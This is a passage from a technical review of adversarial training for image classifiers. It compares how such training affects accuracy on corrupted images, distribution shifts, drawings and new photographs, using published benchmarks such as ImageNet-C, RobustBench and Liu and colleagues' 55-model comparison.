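Another approach includes some of the natural changes in the perturbation set. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) let the adversary change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, and add an ℓ∞ perturbation, in any order. The order matters because, for example, halving every pixel value and then adding 0.25 gives a brighter image than adding 0.25 and then halving.

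With A_k for the k-th kind of change, δ_k for its strength and π for the order, the adversary solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,\delta}\; L\left(\theta,\;A_{\pi(n)}\left(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x;\delta_{\pi(1)})\cdots;\delta_{\pi(n)}\right),\;y\right)$$

Six changes have 720 possible orders, so Hsiung and colleagues search for a harmful order by gradient steps:

1. Adjust the strength of each change with PGD, keeping it inside a fixed interval.
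2. Keep a table of weights for how likely each change is to come at each position, and build a blended image in which every position applies all the changes in proportion to their weights.
3. Move the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the blended image, then rescale the table so that every row and column adds up to 1.
4. Turn the table into a single order that uses each change once.

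Compared with a random order, the learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Networks trained against the combined attack beat other adversarially trained networks by 30–60% on average under attacks on colour, light and rotation, and by 15–22% when the attacker could use every available type of attack.

These are gains in adversarial accuracy, but some of them should carry over to corruptions. A network that withstands the worst brightness in an interval also withstands every other brightness in it, so its average accuracy over that interval is at least as high as its worst-case accuracy. Combining changes extends this bound to more corruptions. For example, the benchmark's contrast corruption is roughly a multiplication followed by a brightening, which neither change can produce alone. The bound holds only for the types and strengths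 of change the adversary covers, so it doesn't apply to blur or snow.

### Frequency-based methods

The frequency account suggests changing the training images instead of adding more attacks. *HybridAugment++* (2023) introduces augmentations that make networks rely less on high frequencies and more on phase than on amplitude. Its conclusion describes its results as "competitive to or better than state-of-the-art" on clean accuracy, corruption accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images. "Competitive" could include a small loss on any of these, so the claim is not evidence of a gain on all four.

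Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, keep adversarial training but add a pooling layer to the network. The layer is built on the Haar wavelet, which splits a signal into averages and differences of neighbouring values. For example, the row 8, 4, 6, 2 becomes the averages 6 and 4 and the half-differences 2 and 2. Adding the fastest wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, changes only the differences, so it has little effect on a layer that relies on the averages.

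Yan and colleagues evaluate clean accuracy and resistance to several kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report good resistance, especially in wide networks. They also find few errors at high frequencies in a Fourier heat map, but the fog losses in Yin and colleagues' tests showed that such a map can't replace a corruption score. Yan and colleagues' theory restates classical bounds on the wavelet coefficients of smooth functions, and those bounds do not limit a trained network's error on attacked or corrupted images.

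### Strong augmentation and the 2026 corruption methods

Combining adversarial training with strong augmentation gives the same pattern of gains and losses. In the AugMax experiments on CIFAR-100, a network trained with both AugMix and PGD was more accurate on corrupted images than one trained ordinarily. But it was 11 points less accurate on corrupted images, and 16 points less accurate on clean images, than a network trained with AugMix alone.

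Kireev and colleagues avoided this loss by using small budgets, but, as the budget sweeps showed, such budgets leave little resistance to large attacks.

Two corruption methods from 2026 leave out attacks. One of them, *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), changes the filters in a network's first layers during the first epochs of training. It keeps the half whose output changes least when the image is corrupted and replaces the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the ones it kept. The method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

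The same team found that the first layers are most stable on corrupted images early in training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), they either freeze those layers early, which gave 42.5% on ImageNet-C, or return them to an earlier state partway through training, which gave 43.1%. Adding freezing to AugMix slightly lowered the mCE, from 71.7 to 70.8, and left clean accuracy at about 76%. These results don't cover adversarial accuracy.

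Neither paper lists adversarial accuracy among its measures. The second paper describes its networks as more reliable in the worst case because their loss rises less when the researchers move an image in random directions. But an attack follows the gradient, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so this result gives little reason to expect resistance to attacks.

### Re-estimating batch statistics

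Networks with batch normalization can also adapt after training. They normally scale their signals using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. If every test image has low contrast, the signals in the first layer vary less than they did in training, so the later layers receive signals that are too weak. An engineer can instead recompute the mean and standard deviation from a batch of test images, without labels or new weights. At half contrast, the new standard deviation is about half the old one, so dividing by it restores the signals to their usual size.

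This repair is attractive for adversarially trained networks because they do worst on fog and contrast. Yang and colleagues' pathway paper tested one such method, by Philipp Benz and colleagues, on the most severe ImageNet-C images. It reached 31.5% accuracy, compared with about 42% for the best of the eight adaptation methods in the test. However, the test did not include adversarially trained networks or adversarial attacks.

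Recomputing the statistics works best when all images in a batch have the same kind of damage. It also lets an attacker who controls some images in the batch shift the statistics for the others. Recomputing enlarges attacks too, because if the layer doubles the signals from a half-contrast image, it also doubles whatever the attacker has added. A change of 4/255 then has the same effect as a change of 8/255 on a normal image.

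### Attacks on images that have already changed

A network can do well on corrupted images and on attacked images but fail when an image is both. The joint accuracy is the chance that

$$f(c(x)+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\mathcal{S}$$

Accuracy under a corruption and an attack together can never be higher than accuracy under the corruption alone, and it can be far below accuracy under either one alone. For example, the adversarially trained classifier from the two-band model in the section on image frequencies has 84.6% accuracy on clean inputs, and halving the contrast does not change that. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 lowers accuracy to 69.5% at full contrast. At half contrast, the same attack lowers it to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, because the evidence is halved but the attack is not.

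Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested both kinds of robustness together, using images from a different source instead of synthetic corruptions. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several image collections and tested them on one held out from training. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in %, averaged over four runs, under AutoAttack at the same budget. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, give the share of correctly classified clean images that were still classified correctly under attack.

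| Dataset | Clean, new source: ordinary | Clean, new source: adversarial | Attacked, familiar sources | Attacked, new source | Survived, familiar | Survived, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 82 | 75 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 | 73 | 65 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 74 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 | 74 | 14 |

Ordinary networks scored below 0.4% under attack on every new source, so adversarial training clearly helps there. On the first three datasets, most of the resistance to attack carries over, and adversarial accuracy falls mainly because the network recognizes fewer of the new pictures even without an attack. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the resistance nearly disappears. These photographs are often dark, so a loss of contrast like the one in the two-band model might contribute,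 but the study does not test this.

Along with these gains, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on every new source, by 5 to 17 points. TRADES, a variant that penalizes the network when its predictions differ between an image and its altered copy, was 1 to 6 points more accurate under attack on the new sources than standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was a further 2 to 4 points lower on three of them and about the same on VLCS. On medical images, Alhamoud and colleagues report that training on attacks made resistance to them carry over much better, with little effect on clean accuracy.

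### A driving system trained on attacks and weather

In driving, the gain seems to come with much less of a tradeoff. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to systems that turn pictures from six cameras on a car into a map of the road seen from above. The module repairs the system's internal map without changing the existing system. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then uses the prediction to pick out trustworthy evidence from the damaged current pictures.

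During training, each current frame had one of five kinds of damage: a one-step attack, PGD, fog, brightening or lost camera frames. The module learned to reproduce the map the system would have made from clean pictures. Zhuo and colleagues then tested it on the same five kinds and on five new ones, including snow and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The scores below are the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over three strengths.

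| System | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner (new) | Fog | Snow (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| SimpleBEV with RESBev | 55.9 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 47.0 | 38.9 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 38.9 |

Clean scores rise slightly, and attacks and weather do much less harm, even kinds not seen in training. The PGD budgets went up to 4/255. The main drawback is speed, as BEVFormer slows from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second.

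The repaired systems score almost the same whatever the damage. SimpleBEV with the module stays between 33.6% and 33.9% on fog, snow, darkness, noise and dead cameras at every strength, which suggests that it relies mostly on its prediction and little on the damaged images. When Zhuo and colleagues removed the part that uses the current frame, the systems kept at least 91% of their average score under the familiar kinds of damage. Relying on earlier frames is a reasonable defence for a car, since the road changes little between frames, but a classifier that is given one photograph has no earlier frame to use.

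The comparison also lacks an ordinary system trained on the same five kinds of damage, so the tables don't show how much that training alone would help. The unmodified systems had no training on damaged pictures and were unusually fragile. Brightening the pictures by 30% cut SimpleBEV's score from 55.7% to 21.4%.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on weather because Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether the attacker's gradients passed through the added module. If they didn't, the attack did not account for the module's defense. One result suggests this happened. SimpleBEV with the module scored 30.8% under PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 5 steps, but 32.4% with a budget of 4/255 and 15 steps. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the stronger attack should do at least as much harm if it targets the whole system.

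## Do more data, pretraining and vision transformers remove the conflict?

On ImageNet, more data, pretraining and vision transformers have not removed the conflict. There is strong evidence that larger models and more training data make networks more accurate on corrupted images, but an adversarially trained network usually remains much less accurate on them than an ordinary network of the same design. This gap narrows only slightly as networks grow. Only one architecture seemed to gain from adversarial training, and it was probably compared with a weak ordinary network.

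### The benchmark of 55 models

Liu and colleagues compared convolutional networks and vision transformers under four kinds of training:

- Ordinary training on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images.
- Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes, before training on ImageNet itself.
- Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden patches.
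- Adversarial training with three steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images and used ten sets of test images, including ImageNet-C and several sets of drawings and new photographs.

They report ImageNet-C results as 1 − mCE, in %, so higher is better. AlexNet is the baseline and scores 0. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 23.3, so its errors average 76.7% of AlexNet's. One point on this scale corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy.

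In the table, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, and Swin is a transformer that processes an image at several scales. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K without adversarial training. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy: ordinary / pretrained / adversarial | ImageNet-C score: ordinary / pretrained / adversarial | Under attack |
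|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 / – / 66.1 | 23.3 / – / 15.3 | 34.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 / – / 70.1 | 40.4 / – / 18.5 | 39.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 / 86.6 / 78.1 | 55.4 / 63.7 / 40.7 | 60.1 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 / 81.4 / 70.2 | 32.0 / 47.1 / 27.8 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 / 84.6 / 73.4 | 34.3 / 57.5 / 36.6 | 49.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 / 85.1 / 76.8 | 45.6 / 56.4 / 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Swin-L | – / 86.3 / 78.7 | – / 61.3 / 43.4 | 62.3 |

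The benchmark has 14 architectures with both an ordinary network trained only on ImageNet and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training lowered ImageNet-C scores for 13 of them, by 4 to 22 points.

The drop in clean accuracy explains the loss on corrupted images less well for the stronger networks. ResNet-50 lost 9.8 points on clean images and about 6 on corrupted ones, while ConvNeXt-L lost 6.2 and about 12.

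However, a modern adversarially trained network can still be more robust to corruptions than an older ordinary one. ConvNeXt-L with adversarial training is about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary ResNet-152 (78.1% and 78.2%) and scores ten points higher on ImageNet-C. Replacing that ResNet-152 with the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L would improve robustness to both adversarial attacks and corruptions, but an ordinary ConvNeXt-L would improve corruption robustness far more.

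The size of the loss also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 score within about three points of each other on ImageNet-C. Their ordinary versions are 17 points apart, so the loss is 8 points for ResNet-50 and 22 for Wide ResNet-50. The ordinary Wide ResNet-50 is more accurate on clean images than the much deeper ResNet-152, which suggests it had a better training recipe.

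Training with a larger perturbation budget seems to hurt corruption robustness more. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-152, trained at 4/255, scores 24.4 on ImageNet-C. Another team's ResNet-152, which was trained with a larger budget and also has denoising layers, scores 17.5. (The paper gives that budget as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.) This second network is probably the one Rusak and colleagues tested, since the 35.0% accuracy they measured corresponds to about the same score.

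Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of adversarially trained networks levels off as corruptions become severe. They argue that severe corruption destroys texture, while adversarial training teaches a network to rely on shape. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues' network trained with a small perturbation budget overtook its ordinary counterpart at the strongest severity, but in Liu and colleagues' tests the leveling off did not make up for the average loss of accuracy.

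### Is the gain for ViT-B real?

The exception was ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, whose score rose from 34.3 to 36.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers lack the useful assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks, and that adversarial examples make up for this by acting as extra training data.

Different training recipes are at least as likely an explanation. Liu and colleagues collected most of their ordinary networks from other sources but trained the adversarial transformers themselves. They trained these for 300 epochs with colour changes, random erasing, mixup and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, and averaged the weights during training. They describe the adversarial settings as similar to normal training, but do not report an ordinary ViT-B trained with exactly this recipe.

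The ordinary ViT-B looks undertrained. The ordinary ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many weights but is slightly less accurate on clean images (75.2% against 75.8%). *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in other copies of these networks. ViT-B reached 76.7% and ViT-L only 72.8% when trained on ImageNet alone, but they reached 81.4% and 82.9% with ImageNet-21K pretraining.

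ViT-B can do much better on corruptions without adversarial training. With self-supervised pretraining, Liu and colleagues' ViT-B scored 49.4 on ImageNet-C, nearly 13 points above the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training lowered the smaller ViT-S's score by 4.2 points, even though its ordinary version also looks weak.

The recipe has a large effect on adversarial training too. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-S without the extra augmentation, then added its pieces one at a time. Clean accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.6%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.7% to 55.6%. Most of the gain came from mixup, which also helped on fog and contrast in Laugros and colleagues' experiments.

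Comparisons between adversarially trained architectures have the same problem. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*) note that the ResNet-101 from this benchmark was trained on a shorter schedule and with a different optimizer than ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Some of the transformers' lead over ResNets may come from these training differences.

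### Scale and corruption robustness

Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on more images raised the ImageNet-C score of every network they tested it on. The gain was largest for plain vision transformers. ViT-L rose from 35.4 to 65.3, the best result in the benchmark, while ConvNeXt-L rose from 55.4 to 63.7. Self-supervised pretraining raised ViT-L to 56.2, but ResNet-50 only from 23.3 to 26.1.

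Transformers have no clear advantage over modern convolutional networks. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L beat the best transformer, which scored 52.0. Liu and colleagues therefore credit features that modern designs share, such as splitting the image into patches and using larger filters, rather than the transformer's attention mechanism.

Zimmerli and colleagues covered a much wider range of data, with 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They averaged each model's attack success rate (the share of correct answers lost) over six kinds of change: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, added objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions. The fitted line for this failure rate, in %, is

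$$\text{failure rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

Ten times as much data lowers the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for ten times as many weights. Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the full range in the study, lowers the predicted rate from 36% to 23%, about as much as a single tenfold increase in model size.

These two slopes cannot be added because each line was fitted separately and models with more training data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). Each slope therefore includes part of the other effect. The average also mixes corruptions with very different changes, so 3.2 points is not an estimate for ImageNet-C.

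How the data was chosen also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, a self-supervised model trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. The SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions, nearly matched it but used about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the line predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to noisy web data. Swinv2-L, with only ImageNet-21K pretraining, reached 16.8%.

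That comparison shows that scale helps with many kinds of change. But none of its 36 models had trained against attacks within a norm ball, so it doesn't show whether scale reduces the drawbacks of adversarial training.

Scale does not make adversarial training unnecessary either. In Benz and colleagues' tests, PGD with a tiny ℓ∞ budget of 0.3/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 86.3% of images and a pretrained ViT-B on 63.6%. At 1/255, it fooled them on 99.5% and 97.5%. Liu and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K pretraining made ViTs somewhat harder to attack but Swins easier, and that all of these networks were far less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones.

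### Does scale shrink the loss?

Comparing the smallest and largest models in each family in Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows how the loss changes with size. A different team produced the adversarially trained versions of XCiT, another transformer.

| Family | Weights (millions) | Ordinary score | Adversarial score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to 152 | 24 → 57 | 23.3 → 30.7 | 15.3 → 24.4 | 8.0 → 6.3 |
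| ConvNeXt-S to L | 48 → 189 | 50.5 → 55.4 | 36.5 → 40.7 | 14.0 → 14.7 |
| XCiT-S to L | 45 → 180 | 50.1 → 50.2 | 28.5 → 32.0 | 21.6 → 18.2 |
| Swin-S to B | 47 → 84 | 45.1 → 45.6 | 37.1 → 39.3 | 8.0 → 6.3 |

After adversarial training, larger networks score higher on corruptions than smaller ones in all four families. The loss relative to ordinary training shrinks with size by two to three points in three families and grows slightly in ConvNeXt. Changes this small could be partly chance, since each entry is a single network. ViT goes from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.3, but its ordinarily trained networks are a poor baseline.

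The gap is wider when only the ordinary network is pretrained. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L scores 23 points above the adversarially trained one, and the pretrained ViT-B scores 21 points above its counterpart. These comparisons are more relevant to someone who needs only corruption robustness, because pretrained networks are freely available.

More data helps more clearly on CIFAR-10. A Wide ResNet-70-16 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, was trained with extra images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It scores 92.2% on clean images and 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C. At the same budget, Sridhar and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18 scored 83.6% on clean images and 75.5% on a slightly larger set of corruptions. The large network loses 9.4 points from clean to corrupted images and the ResNet-18 loses 8.2, so the large network's entire advantage on corrupted images comes from its higher clean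 accuracy.

A second Wide ResNet-70-16, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and no extra images, reaches 90.9% accuracy on clean images and 84.9% on corrupted ones. Both networks are more accurate on corruptions than the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in earlier sections, which scored 74.6% to 77.3%. But those networks were smaller, and a fair test would need an ordinary network as large as these, trained on the same images. Kireev and colleagues' small ResNet-18 trained with AugMix was more accurate on corruptions than either Wide ResNet.

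Clarysse and colleagues' linear model also gives a reason to expect more data to help. But ImageNet already has over a million images, so a loss that remains there may have another cause.

The largest adversarial training runs have focused on attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet beat the previous records by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1, so adversarial accuracy still improves at this scale. Measuring any loss of accuracy on corrupted images would require ImageNet-C scores for two copies of ViT-g trained on the same images, one with adversarial training and one without.

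Liu and colleagues' networks are still a reasonable guide to the strongest robust ImageNet models. Of the 24 highest-ranked ℓ∞ models that Reznik and colleagues took from RobustBench in February 2025, four were ConvNeXt and Swin networks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and three more built on those networks.

### Adversarially fine-tuning a pretrained model

Another way to use scale is to briefly fine-tune a strong pretrained model against attacks. Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, did this with CrossViT-18, a transformer that processes patches of two sizes. They trained it for about five epochs with the one-step attack at 2/255, with and without rotating the training images by multiples of 90 degrees. The corruption columns give errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The last column gives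 accuracy (%) under 20-step PGD at 2/255.

| Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | mCE | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation | JPEG | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 51.0 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 54.2 | 1.1 |
| Rotations | 79.2 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 67.6 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| Attacks | 64.6 | 88.8 | 109.3 | 104.9 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 2.1 |
| Attacks and rotations | 73.5 | 79.5 | 107.9 | 100.4 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 54.2 |

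Fine-tuning on adversarial examples alone failed to make the network robust to attacks. The network kept 59.9% accuracy under the one-step attack used in training but only 4.2% under ten-step PGD, a case of the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause. Its mCE of 88.8 is therefore weak evidence about how well networks that do resist attacks handle corruptions.

The network fine-tuned on attacks and rotations resists them, but its mCE rose from 51.0 to 79.5. This increase of 28.5 points is larger than any in Liu and colleagues' comparisons, although the attack budget was half theirs. Fine-tuning on rotations alone raised the mCE by 22 points, so most of the increase also appears without attacks. The short fine-tuning used only cropping, mirroring and rotations, so the network may have lost robustness gained from stronger augmentation in its original training.

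Adding attacks to the rotations worsens the result by another 6.4 points. As usual, the transformer does much worse on fog and contrast, where it makes more errors than AlexNet, but improves by about 18 points each on pixelation and JPEG compression. The network trained with attacks and rotations also saw some greyscale images, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

Berrios and Deza had expected a different result because this network was unusually good at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, placing second in a 2022 competition on that task. A network can apparently become more like a brain by one measure and still do worse on foggy images. Reznik and colleagues later compared robust networks with 60 people, using 1,008 images they had generated on which pairs of networks disagreed. Each of four networks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark predicted a person's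 choice between the two labels no better than chance (48.6% to 51.3% of the time), while the majority view of other participants predicted it at least 85% of the time. The images were chosen to provoke disagreement, so they exaggerate the usual gap, but the results make it less plausible that large networks owe their robustness to seeing as people do.

The benefit of pretraining seems to fade during adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B from ImageNet-21K weights and got 77.5% clean accuracy and 57.4% under AutoAttack, against 76.6% and 57.3% from random weights. On 1,000 test images, those differences are negligible. The pretrained weights mainly saved training time. The pretrained network lost clean accuracy at first and then recovered only part of it.

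A ViT-B adversarially trained from CLIP's image weights did worse than one trained from random weights, with 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.7% and 49.7%. Based on the loss curves, Liu and colleagues thought the network was largely relearning its features, perhaps because CLIP's image encoder had been trained to work with a text encoder that was no longer there. They did not measure ImageNet-C accuracy in this experiment. Finding out whether a vision-language model can keep its corruption robustness through adversarial fine-tuning would require testing the same CLIP model on corrupted images before and after.

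### Studies that use "adversarial" for other training

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. In this report's terms, this is ordinary data augmentation with a test corruption, because no adversary searched for harmful changes.

Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It hardly changed accuracy on noisy images, and fine-tuning on noise hardly changed accuracy on blurred ones. Clean accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. Each test used 1,000 images. By contrast, training on noise raised accuracy on blur by about five points in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, though that network was trained from scratch.

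Gao and colleagues describe blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one, but by Yin and colleagues' measure, both mostly affect high frequencies. Blur removes detail and noise adds false detail, and that difference therefore describes the failure to transfer better than a conflict between frequencies does.

Zimmerli and colleagues also use the term "adversarial fine-tuning" for training on fixed patterns. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs with coloured geometric masks on half of the training images. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not masks with new colours.

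## Does adversarial training help on drawings, sketches and new test photographs?

On ImageNet, adversarial training usually makes a network more accurate on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and less accurate on new photographs. The loss on photographs mostly goes with the network's lower clean accuracy, while the gain on renditions comes in spite of it. Six test sets supply most of the evidence:

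- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and toys, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- Stylized ImageNet has ImageNet's own test photographs after a program has repainted them in the style of paintings.
- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, which researchers gathered by repeating the procedure behind the original test set.
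- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of household objects in people's homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A has photographs from 200 classes that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified.

### Results on the six sets

Liu and colleagues tested the networks in their benchmark on all six. The table gives accuracy in %, with the ordinary network before the arrow and the adversarially trained one after it. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, cover the 14 architectures for which the benchmark has both versions trained only on ImageNet.

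| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Average change (points) | Architectures that improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9 → 66.1 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 | −7.1 | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 46.6 → 53.5 | +5.9 | 13 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.4 → 13.2 | 23.9 → 25.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 | +3.5 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 32.4 → 39.3 | +2.5 | 8 |
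| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 74.2 → 66.2 | 72.3 → 64.5 | −8.3 | 0 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 | −8.3 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 → 2.6 | 41.3 → 14.1 | 35.8 → 13.1 | −15.3 | 1 |

Wide ResNet-50, whose ordinary version is unusually strong, is the only architecture that gets worse on renditions with adversarial training. The two plain vision transformers, whose ordinary versions are weak, inflate the average gains. Without them, the average gains are 4.1 points on renditions, 2.5 on stylized images and 1.1 on sketches.

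Two other teams' adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed the same pattern. They scored 38.3% and 39.4% on renditions, above the ordinary network's 35.4%, but 20.9% and 20.8% on sketches, below its 23.0%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNetV2 about as much as it does on clean images. It lowers ObjectNet accuracy by the same number of points, but that is 38% of the ordinary networks' accuracy, compared with 12% on ImageNetV2. The one improvement on ImageNet-A is not evidence that adversarial training helps, since the set consists of images that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong.

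ImageNet-21K pretraining is a better option than adversarial training for accuracy on drawings. Ordinary networks with this pretraining were more accurate than adversarially trained ones on sketches in all eight architectures that allow the comparison, and on renditions in seven. They were also more accurate on new photographs. Adversarially trained networks were more accurate only on stylized images, in six of the eight architectures.

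### Texture and shape

A sketch loses most of an object's colour and texture but keeps its shape (*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, 2026). *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) therefore uses renditions and sketches to test how much a network depends on texture. An attacker with a small budget can change the fine texture of a cat's fur but can hardly move the cat's outline, so adversarial training should make a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

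The two-band model from the section on image frequencies shows when such a shift helps. Let the low band stand for shape and the faint high band for texture, and change only the texture. With the same weights as before, accuracy in % is:

| Texture in the test image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the object, as in a photograph | 92.1 | 84.6 |
| None | 84.1 | 84.1 |
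| Unrelated to the object | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Typical of the other class | 50.0 | 83.6 |

The adversarially trained classifier does better than the ordinary one when texture is misleading, as with brush strokes. It has no advantage when texture is missing, because the ordinary classifier can still use the shape. On photographs it does worse, because it makes less use of texture, which is good evidence there.

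The benchmark results roughly follow this order. The average gain, as a share of the ordinary networks' accuracy, was 22% on Stylized ImageNet, where every object has the texture of a painting; 14% on renditions; and 8% on sketches, which have little texture. The model doesn't explain why ResNet-50 got worse on sketches. Thin pencil lines are also fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail may miss some of the drawing.

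Liu and colleagues conclude that a preference for shape helps with changes of style but not with new viewpoints or uncommon objects. A possible reason is that a chair's outline changes a lot when someone photographs it from above or lays it on its side, while the wood looks much the same. Earlier researchers had expected a preference for shape to help with natural changes in general.

The preference for shape is also modest by human standards. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An adversarially trained network chose the shape much less often than people did, and less often than networks whose training imitated the development of human vision. Like the ordinary network, it grouped images mainly by scene rather than by the shape of the object. The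 study trained only one network of each type.

### Networks with equal clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues asked whether any robustness method beats the trend between clean accuracy and accuracy on new photographs. Among 78 ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet accuracy very well (0.95). Adversarial training and the other robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy above this trend, on either set. The networks that beat the trend were mainly ones trained on far more data, though some networks trained on that much data did not beat it.

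Resistance to attacks was no guide either. Its correlation with effective robustness was −0.05 on ImageNetV2 and −0.26 on ObjectNet.

Liu and colleagues' networks allow a similar check without a fitted line, by pairing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of the same clean accuracy (all figures in %):

| Test set | ResNet-152, adversarial | VGG-19, ordinary | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary |
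|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 72.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| ObjectNet | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 5.4 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.2 | 27.6 | 59.4 | 40.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 16.7 | 2.8 | 25.2 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.9 | 17.2 | 45.1 | 27.9 |

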